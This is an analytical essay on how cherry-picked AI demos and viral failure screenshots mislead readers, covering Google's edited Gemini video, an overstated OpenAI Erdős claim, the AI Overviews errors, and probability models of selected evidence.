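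Experts' help is harder to estimate, and a well-chosen hint can remove most of a problem's difficulty. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that the extent of human guidance behind such results is unclear. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, he argued that these projects likely involve mathematically sophisticated users who have not published their prompts, so human insight may have steered the search.

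People also improve the output afterwards. Wouter van Doorn, a regular on Bloom's site, says that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers because the ideas were not his, but that his final proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read than ChatGPT's. A reader who sees only the paper may credit the model with the clarity as well as the idea.

### Editing the recording

*Hands-on with Gemini*, a video Google released in December 2023 to introduce its new model, drew a million views in about a day. In it, a person draws, moves objects and speaks, and Gemini seems to watch and reply immediately. When the person silently makes a series of hand gestures, Gemini quickly identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors.

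Google's staff had filmed the scenes, taken still images from the footage, and given Gemini those images with typed prompts, so the conversation in the video never took place. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg was the first reporter to notice. TechCrunch then compared the scenes in the video with the prompts Google had published in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a separate post by its creative director.

Chen's post starts with Gemini's responses to the gestures one at a time. Gemini described the open hand as a right hand with the fingers spread. It took the fist for a person knocking on a wooden door, and the two extended fingers for the number two. It recognised the game only after Chen put all three pictures into one prompt and added, "Hint: it's a game."

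In another scene in the video, the user asks whether drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the correct order. The typed prompt in Chen's post also told the model to consider the distance from the Sun. For the trick with a ball hidden under one of three cups, the post includes written instructions and two worked examples of how to record a swap. Chen adds that Gemini won't always get this right, and that it sometimes makes mistakes when two empty cups are swapped.

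Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot Bard, defended the video at a conference a few days later, calling it "completely real", as Fortune (2023) reported. She said that the prompts and responses were genuine and that Google had shortened parts for brevity. The video also carried a notice that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, posted another set-up in which Gemini answered the planets question without the hint about the Sun, but the prompts had already told it that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects.

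Gemini probably did produce every answer in the video, as Google maintains, but the editing changed the input. Viewers saw a system that follows live video and speech and works out for itself what is going on. The evidence shows only that Gemini could interpret selected photographs when someone told it what to look for. That was still a respectable ability in 2023, as TechCrunch said of the gestures, but the notice about speed and length gave viewers no sign of the difference.

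Chen's post revealed more about Gemini's limits than most demos do, including its mistakes with single gestures. But Google linked to it in the video's description, where viewers had to expand the text to find it. TechCrunch also complained that Google had not said whether the video showed the Gemini model already available or a stronger one due the following year.

### Checking the claim

A publisher can report a model's output accurately but misjudge its significance. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the claim to a post by the mathematician Mark Sellke, who had described the ten problems as "listed as open".

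Bloom, who kept the list, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained solutions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Fortune (2025) reported that the original post disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologised.

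The researchers intended to do a literature search from the start. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they gave the model a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the problem was labeled "open". They never saw it falsely claim to have found a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress.

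Finding these papers is useful work. They may describe the same problem in other words or belong to another field, so a mathematician often has to guess the right search phrase, whereas GPT-5 could start from the statement of the problem. A claim about search would have been accurate, but Weil described problems "listed as open" as "unsolved".

Others knew about that episode and still made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that he and Price believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously before any human had solved it. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully. Barreto and Price's solution to problem 728, ten days later, was their first for which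 nobody could find an earlier proof.

In both cases people could correct the claim because the list was public and had attentive readers. Bloom worries about claims that no one checks this way. He sees more and more 100- to 200-page papers for which the person posting had an AI write the proof, check it and produce the text, and he says no human is going to read them.

Lean solves part of this problem, since a proof that passes its checks is almost certainly valid. But a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Problem 741, which DeepMind's agent worked on, concerns the "density" of a set, and "density" has several technical meanings. The agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third is still open. Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is new or important.

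### Results that others can inspect

OpenAI handled a larger claim very differently on 20 May 2026, when it announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, problem 90 on Bloom's list. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians generally believed his conjectured answer, but the model found a counterexample using tools from a distant branch of number theory.

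This time OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper, in which nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance and gave a streamlined version. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Within days, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture of Erdős. A later project translated the 18-page proof into Lean. The translation is 1.2 million lines long, mostly because the proof relies on a deep result that nobody had formalised before.

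Some results are even easier to check. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented an explicit three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when one can reverse a system of polynomial equations. He said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. The counterexample consists of formulas, so other mathematicians can test it by calculation, regardless of how Alpöge found it.

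These results hold up because their correctness doesn't depend on trusting the publisher, but readers still have to take the publisher's word for how they were produced. OpenAI's model was not available to the public, so nobody outside the company could ask it the same question again, and the paper listed its author simply as "OpenAI". Epoch observes that the most impressive AI results in mathematics have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them. The proof shows that the conjecture is false and, if OpenAI's account of its origin is right, that the model can produce work of this standard. It doesn't show how often the model does so, at what cost, or how many other famous problems the model had failed to solve.

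Anyone can download the code and the 68 formal statements for Epoch's own test, and for some solutions Epoch has published the model's whole transcript along with the proof.

### What a publisher would have to disclose

Tao's complaint in his lecture went beyond human guidance. He observed that people announce successes and not failures, and often leave out the cost and the number of attempts. It is also often unclear how much of a solution already existed in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that publishers don't systematically run different models on the same problems. Their list concerns mathematics, but most of it applies to any demo, and the Gemini video adds the matter of editing. For a reader to judge a demo, its publisher would have to state:

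- which model and product produced the result, on what date and at what settings, and whether the public can use the same system;
- every task that the publisher tried, and whether anyone chose the tasks after seeing how the model performed on them;
- the number of attempts at each task, including the failures, and who or what decided which attempt counted as the success;
- the money and time spent on all the attempts together, as well as on the one shown;
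- everything that people gave the model, including earlier instructions, worked examples and hints, and anything they corrected or rewrote afterwards;
- every change to the recording, and whether the input that the audience sees is the input that the model received;
- who checked the result and how, and what they found when they looked for earlier solutions;
- the result itself, complete, in a form that others can test.

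A comparison with other models on the same tasks would also help, though a demo isn't misleading just because it lacks one. The same information would let a reader judge a viral failure, where the number of prompts before the screenshot matters just as much.

Outsiders can verify only some of these statements. If the model is public and the prompt is complete, anyone can run it again, and anyone with the expertise can examine a finished proof or program. But the result doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether someone gave a hint along the way. To check that, a reader needs the full logs or an outside body that runs the model itself, as Epoch did. Companies that sell the model have an obvious reason not to volunteer the logs.

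## How examples are chosen and spread

Even a publisher that released full logs could not control which results other people share. Chatbots and search engines produce an enormous number of answers every day, and nearly all of them are seen only by the person who asked. For one to reach millions, a user has to post it and strangers have to repost it, and often a journalist then writes about the reaction. At each step, people choose the answers that are funny or astonishing. When Google's AI Overviews recommended glue as a pizza ingredient in May 2024, the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* noted that nobody knew how many searches the feature got right, "because they're less funny to share on social media".

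### Asking for a wrong answer

Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that almost everyone who asks a chatbot to count the R's in "strawberry" wants a wrong answer to talk about, not the information itself. He imagines someone who reads that Google's AI recommends eating rocks and tries the question at home. If Google has fixed the fault, the AI replies that people should eat no rocks, and the user is disappointed. Because the right answer is no use to that user, Sarkar calls the wrong one "correct" within the conversation it contributes to.

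He distinguishes two thresholds. A question crosses the private one when one person asks it for the pleasure of a wrong answer, and the public one when so many people do this that an observer can assume by default that anyone asking it wants to join the joke. After that, the question can circulate only if the answer is reliably wrong. The number of people who report a famous error is therefore weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use, because most of them went looking for it.

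Sarkar rejects three common defences of wrong answers:

- The defence from mechanism holds that the question is meaningless for such a system, as when people say that a model reading tokens can't be expected to count letters.
- The defence from context supplies a setting in which the answer would be right. For example, 9.11 is "higher" than 9.9 if the numbers are software versions.
- The "garbage in, garbage out" defence blames the source, such as a joke on a forum.

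In his view, all three shift the blame from the model to the user, for asking a meaningless question, having the wrong context in mind or searching poor material. They also assume that the user wanted a true answer.

Wrong AI answers are useful to the people who share them because they attract attention. Social media users get reposts, which some can turn into money, and news sites earn from the clicks. A Business Insider reporter made and ate a pizza with glue for an article that describes such answers as "funny but apparently rare" and quotes a Google spokesperson in support. Researchers benefit too, because they can explain a stupid answer in one sentence and use it to motivate almost any project to improve AI. Sarkar recalls a workshop presentation, nominally about responsible AI, that was little more than screenshots of such answers.

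He advises researchers to stop presenting such answers as examples of incorrect behaviour, though they may study them as a social phenomenon. He argues that the jokes take up space that could go to real harms, and make any real harms listed beside them look frivolous. Researchers who want to expose real faults have better methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers systematically attack a system.

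This advice goes too far if it rules out every contrived question. A New York Times article from April 2026, also published by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes a test by Thomas Germain, co-host of a BBC podcast. He published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and put himself at the top of its list of contestants. A day later, Google named him first among tech journalists known for eating hot dogs. Nobody needed that information either, but the test showed that one false web page could determine Google's answer, and someone with a product to sell could do the same. Google responded to such demonstrations by calling most of them "unrealistic searches", which is true of this one but doesn't remove the weakness.

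Sarkar himself thinks that people who worry about the public mistaking viral failures for the whole of AI might "wildly overestimate" the effect, since most people can probably tell a viral moment from the state of the technology. This is a charitable assumption, and his essay, which draws on cultural theory, offers no survey to support it. He also accepts that a subtler error could deceive someone without the background to see the joke, and leaves such cases for later work.

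### Glue, rocks and forged screenshots

Google launched AI Overviews for all its US users in mid-May 2024. On 22 May, according to Neowin, an X user posted the Overview for "cheese not sticking to pizza", which suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the advice to a joke a Reddit user had made eleven years earlier. The $60 million in the title is the amount Google pays Reddit each year.

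Another Overview recommended eating at least one small rock a day. The advice came from a satirical article in The Onion that a geological software company had republished on its website.

Google says that some of the other screenshots were forgeries. One, posted on 23 May, appeared to show an Overview stating that it is always safe to leave a dog in a hot car. It drew over 51,000 likes within a day, according to Know Your Meme, and Neowin listed it among the feature's errors. Another appeared to show an Overview suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times reported it as real, then issued a correction on 24 May after a Google spokeswoman denied it was real; the AI Incident Database (2024) keeps a copy of the article. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza, eat rocks* also reported the claim, and Quartz listed it as a viral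 Overview in the same article that reported Google's denial.

Forging a screenshot is the most extreme form of selection, because the forger doesn't even need a run that went wrong. But readers had only Google's word that the Overviews in these screenshots never appeared. Google suggested that anyone who saw such a screenshot try the search themselves, but this was a weak check because answers vary between runs and Google was already showing fewer Overviews. When The New York Times repeated six searches, only one still produced an Overview, according to the article in the AI Incident Database. The glue advice lasted longer, and Fortune (2024) reported on 12 June that it "remains strong".

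### What Google counted

Liz Reid, a Google vice president, replied on 30 May in Google's *AI Overviews*. She wrote that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that the satire was one of the few pages on the question because so little serious writing about it exists. She said Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on the use of satire and forum posts.

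Reid also said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that displays a passage from a web page above the results, but she published no accuracy figure for either. She said Google had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview.

Screenshots don't show how often a feature fails. A dozen bad answers could come from a feature that fails half the time or from one that fails once in a billion searches. Google's count helps because it has a denominator. If the count is right, harmful or obscene Overviews were extremely rare. But it covers only content that breaks Google's rules, so it presumably leaves out an Overview that gives the wrong year for a battle. It also covers only the violations that Google found, and it counts a query once even if a million people type it.

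A failure rate based on a company's own count of total uses can answer the question the company chose, but that may not be the reader's question. Google has an obvious interest in reporting a low rate, but only Google has the full record of searches, so outsiders can't replace its count. They can test its claims on smaller samples.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two features on 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. If "inconsistent" means that both can't be right, at least one was wrong in each of those cases, so two equally accurate features would each have been wrong on at least 16.5% of the pages that showed both. The two could therefore be "on par" on this subject without either being very accurate.

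### Measurements from outside

The errors that such tests find are often dull. Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a headline implying that the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and asked Google when it happened. Google's AI Overview answered that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above an article about it. Punwasi had asked because he wanted to know the answer. The mistake reached the public because The New York Times included it in its article on accuracy.

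For that article Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI. Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) covers 1,609 of the Gemini 3 searches, because Oumi analysed only Overviews whose cited passages it could locate. Of these, 91% contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their cited sources. Oumi makes the model that checked for unsupported claims, and it used the more negative measure in its headline.

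Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Webb replies to the objection about wrong answers that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of the same result on a version Google corrected. The second objection is fair, because a test of hard questions can't give the error rate for all searches. The Decoder adds that the test doesn't show whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results.

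The New York Times article says that Google's AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Applying a 9% error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year gives about 51 million an hour, but only if every search shows an Overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that half of searches show one and reports up to 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7%. That share would cut the figure to about 7 million an hour, though trending queries aren't a fair sample of all searches, and more than half of these concerned sport. With the same error rate, the estimate varies about sevenfold depending on the share of searches assumed to show an Overview.

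Xu and colleagues also split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each one with the pages Google cited. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims and directly contradicted 2.7%. These figures measure faithfulness to the sources, and a claim can be faithful to a page that is wrong. They still weaken Reid's statement that Overviews generally don't make things up, because most of the unsupported claims appeared nowhere in the text the researchers retrieved.

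Google's AI Overviews did much worse on health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 of them in September 2026 and used GPT-4.1 to grade the Overviews against criteria written by doctors. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Where the doctors had listed a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews made that claim. Google had announced extra limits on health Overviews in 2024, yet one appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The questions are longer than typical searches. The accuracy score also reflects what an answer leaves out, so it doesn't mean that 46% of Overviews were false.

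The 2024 screenshots showed that Google's AI Overviews make mistakes, but gave a misleading picture of what kind. A person who laughs at advice to eat rocks may still believe a wrong date or a wrong instruction about a child's head injury. Ortiz, who covers AI for a living, writes in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that she usually trusts whatever Google's AI tells her. Sarkar may be right that few people take the famous answers seriously, but people rarely share the errors that are most likely to deceive someone.

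### How successes spread

People select impressive demos in a similar way. Those who post demos want admiration, so they have little use for a mediocre result, just as people who post failures for laughs have little use for a correct count of the R's in "strawberry". Companies want to win customers, which is why Google edited its Gemini video to show the model at its best. Users gain followers by posting an agent's finished program and have little reason to post the three attempts that crashed.

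Investors also follow these results, and some publish their own scenarios. Early in 2026 the investment research firm Citrini published a scenario for 2028 in which AI agents quickly copy commercial software and a $200 monthly subscription does the work of a product manager paid $180,000 a year. The scenario, which Citrini did not call a forecast, drew millions of views. Such a scenario depends on AI doing the work reliably and with little supervision, but the examples that make it persuasive show only that AI has done such work at least once.

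Whether an AI result seems impressive depends on what people expect. Sarkar's collection includes a 2024 post announcing, apparently as a joke, that an open model had achieved artificial general intelligence because it counted the R's in "strawberry" correctly. The correct answer was worth sharing only because models were already well known for getting the count wrong.

### Two groups who see different products

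In April 2026 Karpathy described two groups to explain why people who follow AI closely disagree so much about it. People in the first tried the free version of ChatGPT in the previous year, laughed at its mistakes, and let the experience shape their view of AI too much. Those in the second pay for the newest agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and use them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They watch these systems finish work that normally takes days or weeks, and he joked that they suffer most from "AI Psychosis". He concluded that the two groups are talking past each other, since a free voice product can get a simple question wrong while a paid agent spends an hour restructuring a large program.

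Willison wrote his note about voice mode on 10 April in response to this post. He dated the model to the GPT-4o era because its stated knowledge cutoff was April 2024. A model's self-description is weak evidence (the voice in Husk's "seventeen" clip identified itself as GPT-6), but Karpathy also described voice mode as an old product.

The use of an old or free model therefore explains many of the voice clips, but not every failure. Newer models have made the same kind of mistake, as GPT-5 Chat did with "blueberry" and GPT-5.5 with "cranberry". In Google's own tests, Gemini 3, which Google had just chosen to improve its Overviews, gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked without search.

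Besides differences in access, Karpathy's post described uneven progress across fields. He wrote that even the $200-a-month models are "peaky", with their most dramatic gains in technical fields and less noticeable improvement in search, writing and advice. He again attributed the technical gains to answers that can be checked and to revenue. This explanation accounts for the failures on newer models, but it is harder to test, because almost any mistake outside programming and mathematics can be blamed on companies neglecting that field. Frequent failures on simple programming or mathematics tasks would count against it.

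Karpathy gave no figures for the size of either group or for how often the paid models fail. Someone who pays for the best agent and uses it only for code also judges from a selected sample, because programmers tend to delegate the kind of work that these systems do best. Finding out how much access matters would require asking both old and new models the same simple question many times.

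## What a selected example can and cannot show

Readers who see a screenshot or a finished proof usually aren't told how many attempts were behind it. That number affects how much the example shows. An observation supports one view of a system over another if it is more probable on the first view, and the likelihood ratio, one probability divided by the other, measures how strong that support is. When somebody has searched many runs for something worth posting, readers learn only that at least one run produced such a result, which is usually far more probable than any particular run producing one.

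### The best of many attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The model fails a single run with probability 1 − p, and it fails N runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. Someone who wants a success to show comes away with nothing only if every run fails, so the chance of at least one success is

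1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a strong system succeeds on 50% of runs and a weak one on 5%. If a publisher runs one of them once and posts whatever happens, a success is ten times as probable from the strong system. A reader who thought the two equally likely should now be 91% confident (10/11) that the system is the strong one. If the publisher instead makes 100 attempts and posts a success if there is one, the same recording is almost no evidence of which system produced it. The strong system is almost certain to succeed at least once, and the weak system does so with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.006, and the reader's confidence should rise only from 50% to 50.1%.

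Failures work the same way, with the failure rate in place of p. Suppose one system gets an easy question wrong on 20% of runs and another on 1%. A failure on a single random run is 20 times as likely with the worse system. But if 1,000 people each ask the question once and someone posts a failure if any occur, there is a 99.996% chance of a posted failure even with the better system, and a posted failure is only 1.00004 times as likely with the worse one.

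| Attempts | Ratio for a shown success (50% against 5%) | Ratio for a shown failure (20% against 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 1.006 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.00004 |

If people enjoy asking a question, they will put it to a popular chatbot far more than 1,000 times. Almost any uneven system will therefore produce both a striking success and a silly failure for the public to see, so a reader who sees both learns very little about which system produced them.

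A search that finds nothing can still be informative. If the publisher makes 100 attempts and none succeeds, the weak system had a 0.6% chance of this result and the strong system had less than one chance in 10³⁰. Likewise, if people keep putting a well-known trick question to a new model and nobody posts a wrong answer, the model probably handles that question well. But readers can rarely be sure that people kept trying the question rather than losing interest in it.

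The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which isn't true of real models. In the SRE-Bench results for GPT-5.6 Sol, failures were concentrated in certain tasks. In the extreme case, the strong system would solve half of all tasks every time, the weak one would solve 5% of them every time, and each would always fail the rest. A hundred attempts at one randomly chosen task would then be no better than a single attempt, and the strong system would still be 10 times as likely to succeed. But a publisher who could choose from 100 different tasks would again have a 99.4% chance of finding a success to show from the weak system. Retrying therefore helps a publisher most when a model is erratic, while picking the task matters more when the model is consistent. Disclosing the number of tries at one prompt doesn't reveal how the publisher picked the task.

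### When selection leaves the evidence standing

Selection weakens an example as evidence only to the extent that a weaker system could also have produced it. Suppose a weak system succeeds once in a billion runs and a strong one once in a hundred, and someone finds a success in a million tries. The strong system was almost certain to produce one, while the weak system had only a 0.1% chance, so the success still favours the strong system by about 1,000 to 1. A success on a single random run would have favoured it by ten million to 1, so selection made the evidence much weaker but still left it strong.

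Readers rarely know how many attempts were made to get a published example, but they can estimate how many it would have taken. A system with a small success rate p has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in roughly 0.69/p attempts. That is about 14 attempts if the rate is 5%, and 693 million if it is one in a billion. If the publisher could not plausibly have made the required number of attempts, luck and persistence don't explain the result.

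This is why OpenAI's proof about unit distances is strong evidence, even though outsiders don't know how many attempts the company made. A system that only strung together plausible mathematical phrases would almost never produce an 18-page proof that leading mathematicians accept, however often it tried. The five Erdős problems that Astra solved in Epoch's test are the same kind of evidence, despite all the failed attempts at others. This argument rules out luck but not human help or an existing solution, which a reader has to check separately. It is also much weaker for short answers, because a model can guess that "seventeen" has four E's.

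A single failure can be just as informative when someone claims near-perfect reliability. Suppose a company says that its system is right 99.99% of the time on some task, and a customer finds a mistake within five tries. If the company's figure were correct, the chance of this would be 0.05%. If the system failed 20% of the time, the chance would be 67%, more than 1,300 times as high. This comparison holds only if the five tries are all the tries. If a million customers each tried the task once and only those who saw a mistake complained, about a hundred complaints would be consistent with the company's figure.

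Husk's first "seventeen" clip passes this test fairly well. He got a wrong count within hours of GPT-Live's launch. If the model had been right 99.9% of the time, he would have needed about 690 conversations for a 50% chance of seeing an error. He was also already known for spelling sketches, so he wasn't simply one unlucky stranger among thousands. The clip is good evidence that the model was far from perfect on this question, but we can't tell from it whether the model was right 30% or 80% of the time.

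People use examples like these to support two kinds of claim. An existence claim states that a system has done something, or got something wrong, at least once. One genuine example is enough to prove it, however many attempts came before. A reliability claim states how often the system does it, so a reader also needs to know about the other attempts. The word "can" blurs the difference. "ChatGPT can't count letters" may mean that it sometimes fails or that it always does, and "AI can do research mathematics" may describe a success rate of 1% or of 99%. Much of the argument about uneven capability draws conclusions about reliability from examples that prove only existence claims.

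### The rule behind the choice

The calculations above depend on knowing how the publisher decides what to post. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) made this point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay about a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie but lets him leave facts out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds do bear blue stamps more often than empty ones. If there are enough signs to choose from, and the buyer treats each one he mentions as if she had found it herself, he can make her believe almost anything.

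Yudkowsky answers that the buyer has also learned that a speaker who follows a certain procedure chose to mention the fact, and she should update on that instead of on the fact alone. In his example, a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on why the speaker reported those flips.

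The same three reported heads can imply very different probabilities that the coin favours heads, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing any results, each head doubles the odds, and the probability is 8/9, or 89%. If the speaker reports three heads whenever there are at least three to report, the report multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, and the probability is 59%. If the speaker lists every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability falls to 6%.

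A user who posts the first answer she received, whatever it was, is like the speaker who picked the flips in advance, but most people who post transcripts are like the speaker who looks for heads. In the preceding essay, *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky contrasts the clever arguer with a curious inquirer, who examines the signs before writing down a conclusion. The inquirer's conclusion depends on what is in the box, while the arguer's depends only on which owner paid him more.

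Yudkowsky also warns readers not to use filtering as a reason to ignore evidence they dislike. Someone annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows the subject well enough to have heard the best points on her own side. Learning that the other side selected its evidence therefore gives her no reason to imagine further evidence in her favour, and "a blue stamp on box B is still evidence". An enthusiast who dismisses every AI failure as cherry-picked but takes every demo at face value discounts for selection on one side only, as does a sceptic who does the reverse.

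He considers whether two biased speakers can make up for each other, as the prosecution and defence are supposed to do in court. For a choice between two boxes, he thinks this works almost as well as relying on one honest inquirer. It works less well for uneven capability, because an enthusiast will present a system's best success and a sceptic its worst failure, leaving out the ordinary results that a typical user gets.

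Evidence that looks favourable can count against a claim once we account for how it was selected. *Biased information as anti-information* (Gwern, 2012) reproduces a calculation from an online chat about an advocate who presents only his best arguments. The quality of his arguments averages 1.05 if his claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. He has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. Taken alone, these favour the claim by 2.3 to 1. But the listener also knows that the other six scored below 1.07, which is much more probable if the claim is false. Together, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.40, which counts against the claim. If the advocate had only six arguments to choose from, the same four would give a ratio of 1.29 and support the claim.

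Gwern marks his confidence in these notes as "unlikely", and the result depends on the assumption that advocates know their best arguments and use them. If they do, viewers may reasonably lower their opinion of a model when a company with a huge budget and strong reasons to impress publishes a modest demo. Similarly, users may reasonably trust a model more if determined critics spend weeks on it and find only an obscure slip.

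### A sender who picks one anecdote

Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating with Anecdotes*, worked out what happens when the speaker and the listener both understand the situation. They model a sender and a receiver, such as a politician and an investor who wants to know the state of the economy. The truth is a number θ. The sender has n anecdotes, each equal to the truth plus a random error:

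xᵢ = θ + εᵢ

The sender may send exactly one, and she can't alter it. The receiver then chooses an action a. He wants a to be as close as possible to θ + M_R, where M_R is his personal preference, while she wants it close to θ + M_S, where M_S is hers. Each one's loss is the squared distance between the action and their own ideal.

The sender can't fool the receiver on average. He knows n, her preference and how the errors are distributed, so if her anecdotes tend to overshoot the truth by an amount δ, he subtracts δ. But if he is going to subtract δ anyway, she gains by overshooting a little more. This would escalate without limit except that anecdotes far from the truth are thinly scattered. Sending one makes his estimate less precise, and his mistakes cost her too. The two pressures balance when

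r − δ = M_S − M_R

where r is how far from the truth she aims and δ is how far her anecdotes land on average. When their preferences agree, she can aim at the truth and send the anecdote closest to it. As their preferences move apart, she comes to send the most extreme one she has. His estimate is still right on average, but he has lost precision, and both of them are worse off for it.

A better-informed sender can be worse to listen to. Suppose the receiver can hear from either an expert with a vast number of anecdotes and very different preferences, or a friend who shares his preferences but has only two anecdotes. Which one he should choose depends on how often extreme anecdotes occur. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the extremes of a large sample lie close together. The largest of 1,000 draws is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the truth, and varies between samples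 by only about 0.35 standard deviations. The receiver can subtract 3.2 standard deviations from the largest draw to get a good estimate, so a sufficiently well-informed expert is the better choice, however biased.

The Laplace distribution has fatter tails, so very large errors are more common, and the most extreme anecdote stays unpredictable however many the expert has. With the distribution's scale set to 1, the variance of the receiver's estimate approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, as the expert's collection grows. A single random anecdote has a variance of 2, so the one the expert picks from a very large collection is only slightly more informative. If the friend knows the truth and sends the nearer of his two anecdotes, the variance is only 0.5. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, with these tails, the receiver does better with the friend however many anecdotes the expert has, if the expert's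 preferences differ enough from the receiver's.

An AI company that can search millions of runs for the best one is like the expert, and so is a comedian who can record as many takes as he likes. A colleague who tried the model on two ordinary tasks and reports the more typical result is like the friend. Whether the friend is more informative depends on how fat the tails are, and nobody seems to have measured that for AI examples. Uneven capability makes fat tails plausible, because a system whose performance varies widely between tasks should have unusually impressive successes and unusually stupid failures.

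The model assumes that the audience knows how many runs the sender had and adjusts for it. People who see a demo or a screenshot usually don't know the number of runs, so they don't know how much to subtract. It is also unclear whether they would do the subtraction if they did know. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) studies how people judge AI. The model also treats the truth as a single number, but the truth about an uneven system is a long list of success rates. Each of these differences makes an extreme example less informative to real readers than to the receiver in the model.

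Haghtalab and colleagues also consider a sender who can commit in advance to a rule for choosing anecdotes, as a newspaper with a reputation to protect might. For common error distributions and a large enough stock of anecdotes, the sender's best rule is to send the most representative one, even if the sender and receiver have very different preferences. The receiver would correct for any other rule, so the sender would lose precision and gain nothing. A company could make this kind of commitment by announcing a fixed list of tasks and promising to publish the first run of each. In theory, both the company and its readers would benefit, but only if readers believed the promise.

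### Can a failure hide an ability?

Many enthusiasts argue that a success proves that a model has an ability, whereas a failure may show only that someone wrote a poor prompt or had an unlucky run. They are right about successes that chance can't explain, and often right about failures too. A comment in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* gives an example of a misleading failure. Users of GPT-3 could set its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At zero the model is deterministic and gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so a hundred identical failures amount to only one observation. A different setting, combined with ranking several answers, might give the right answer almost every time.

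Cognitive scientists have a more general version of the argument. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge and performance as what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" still know how to conjugate "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but when psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object that floated without support. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew.

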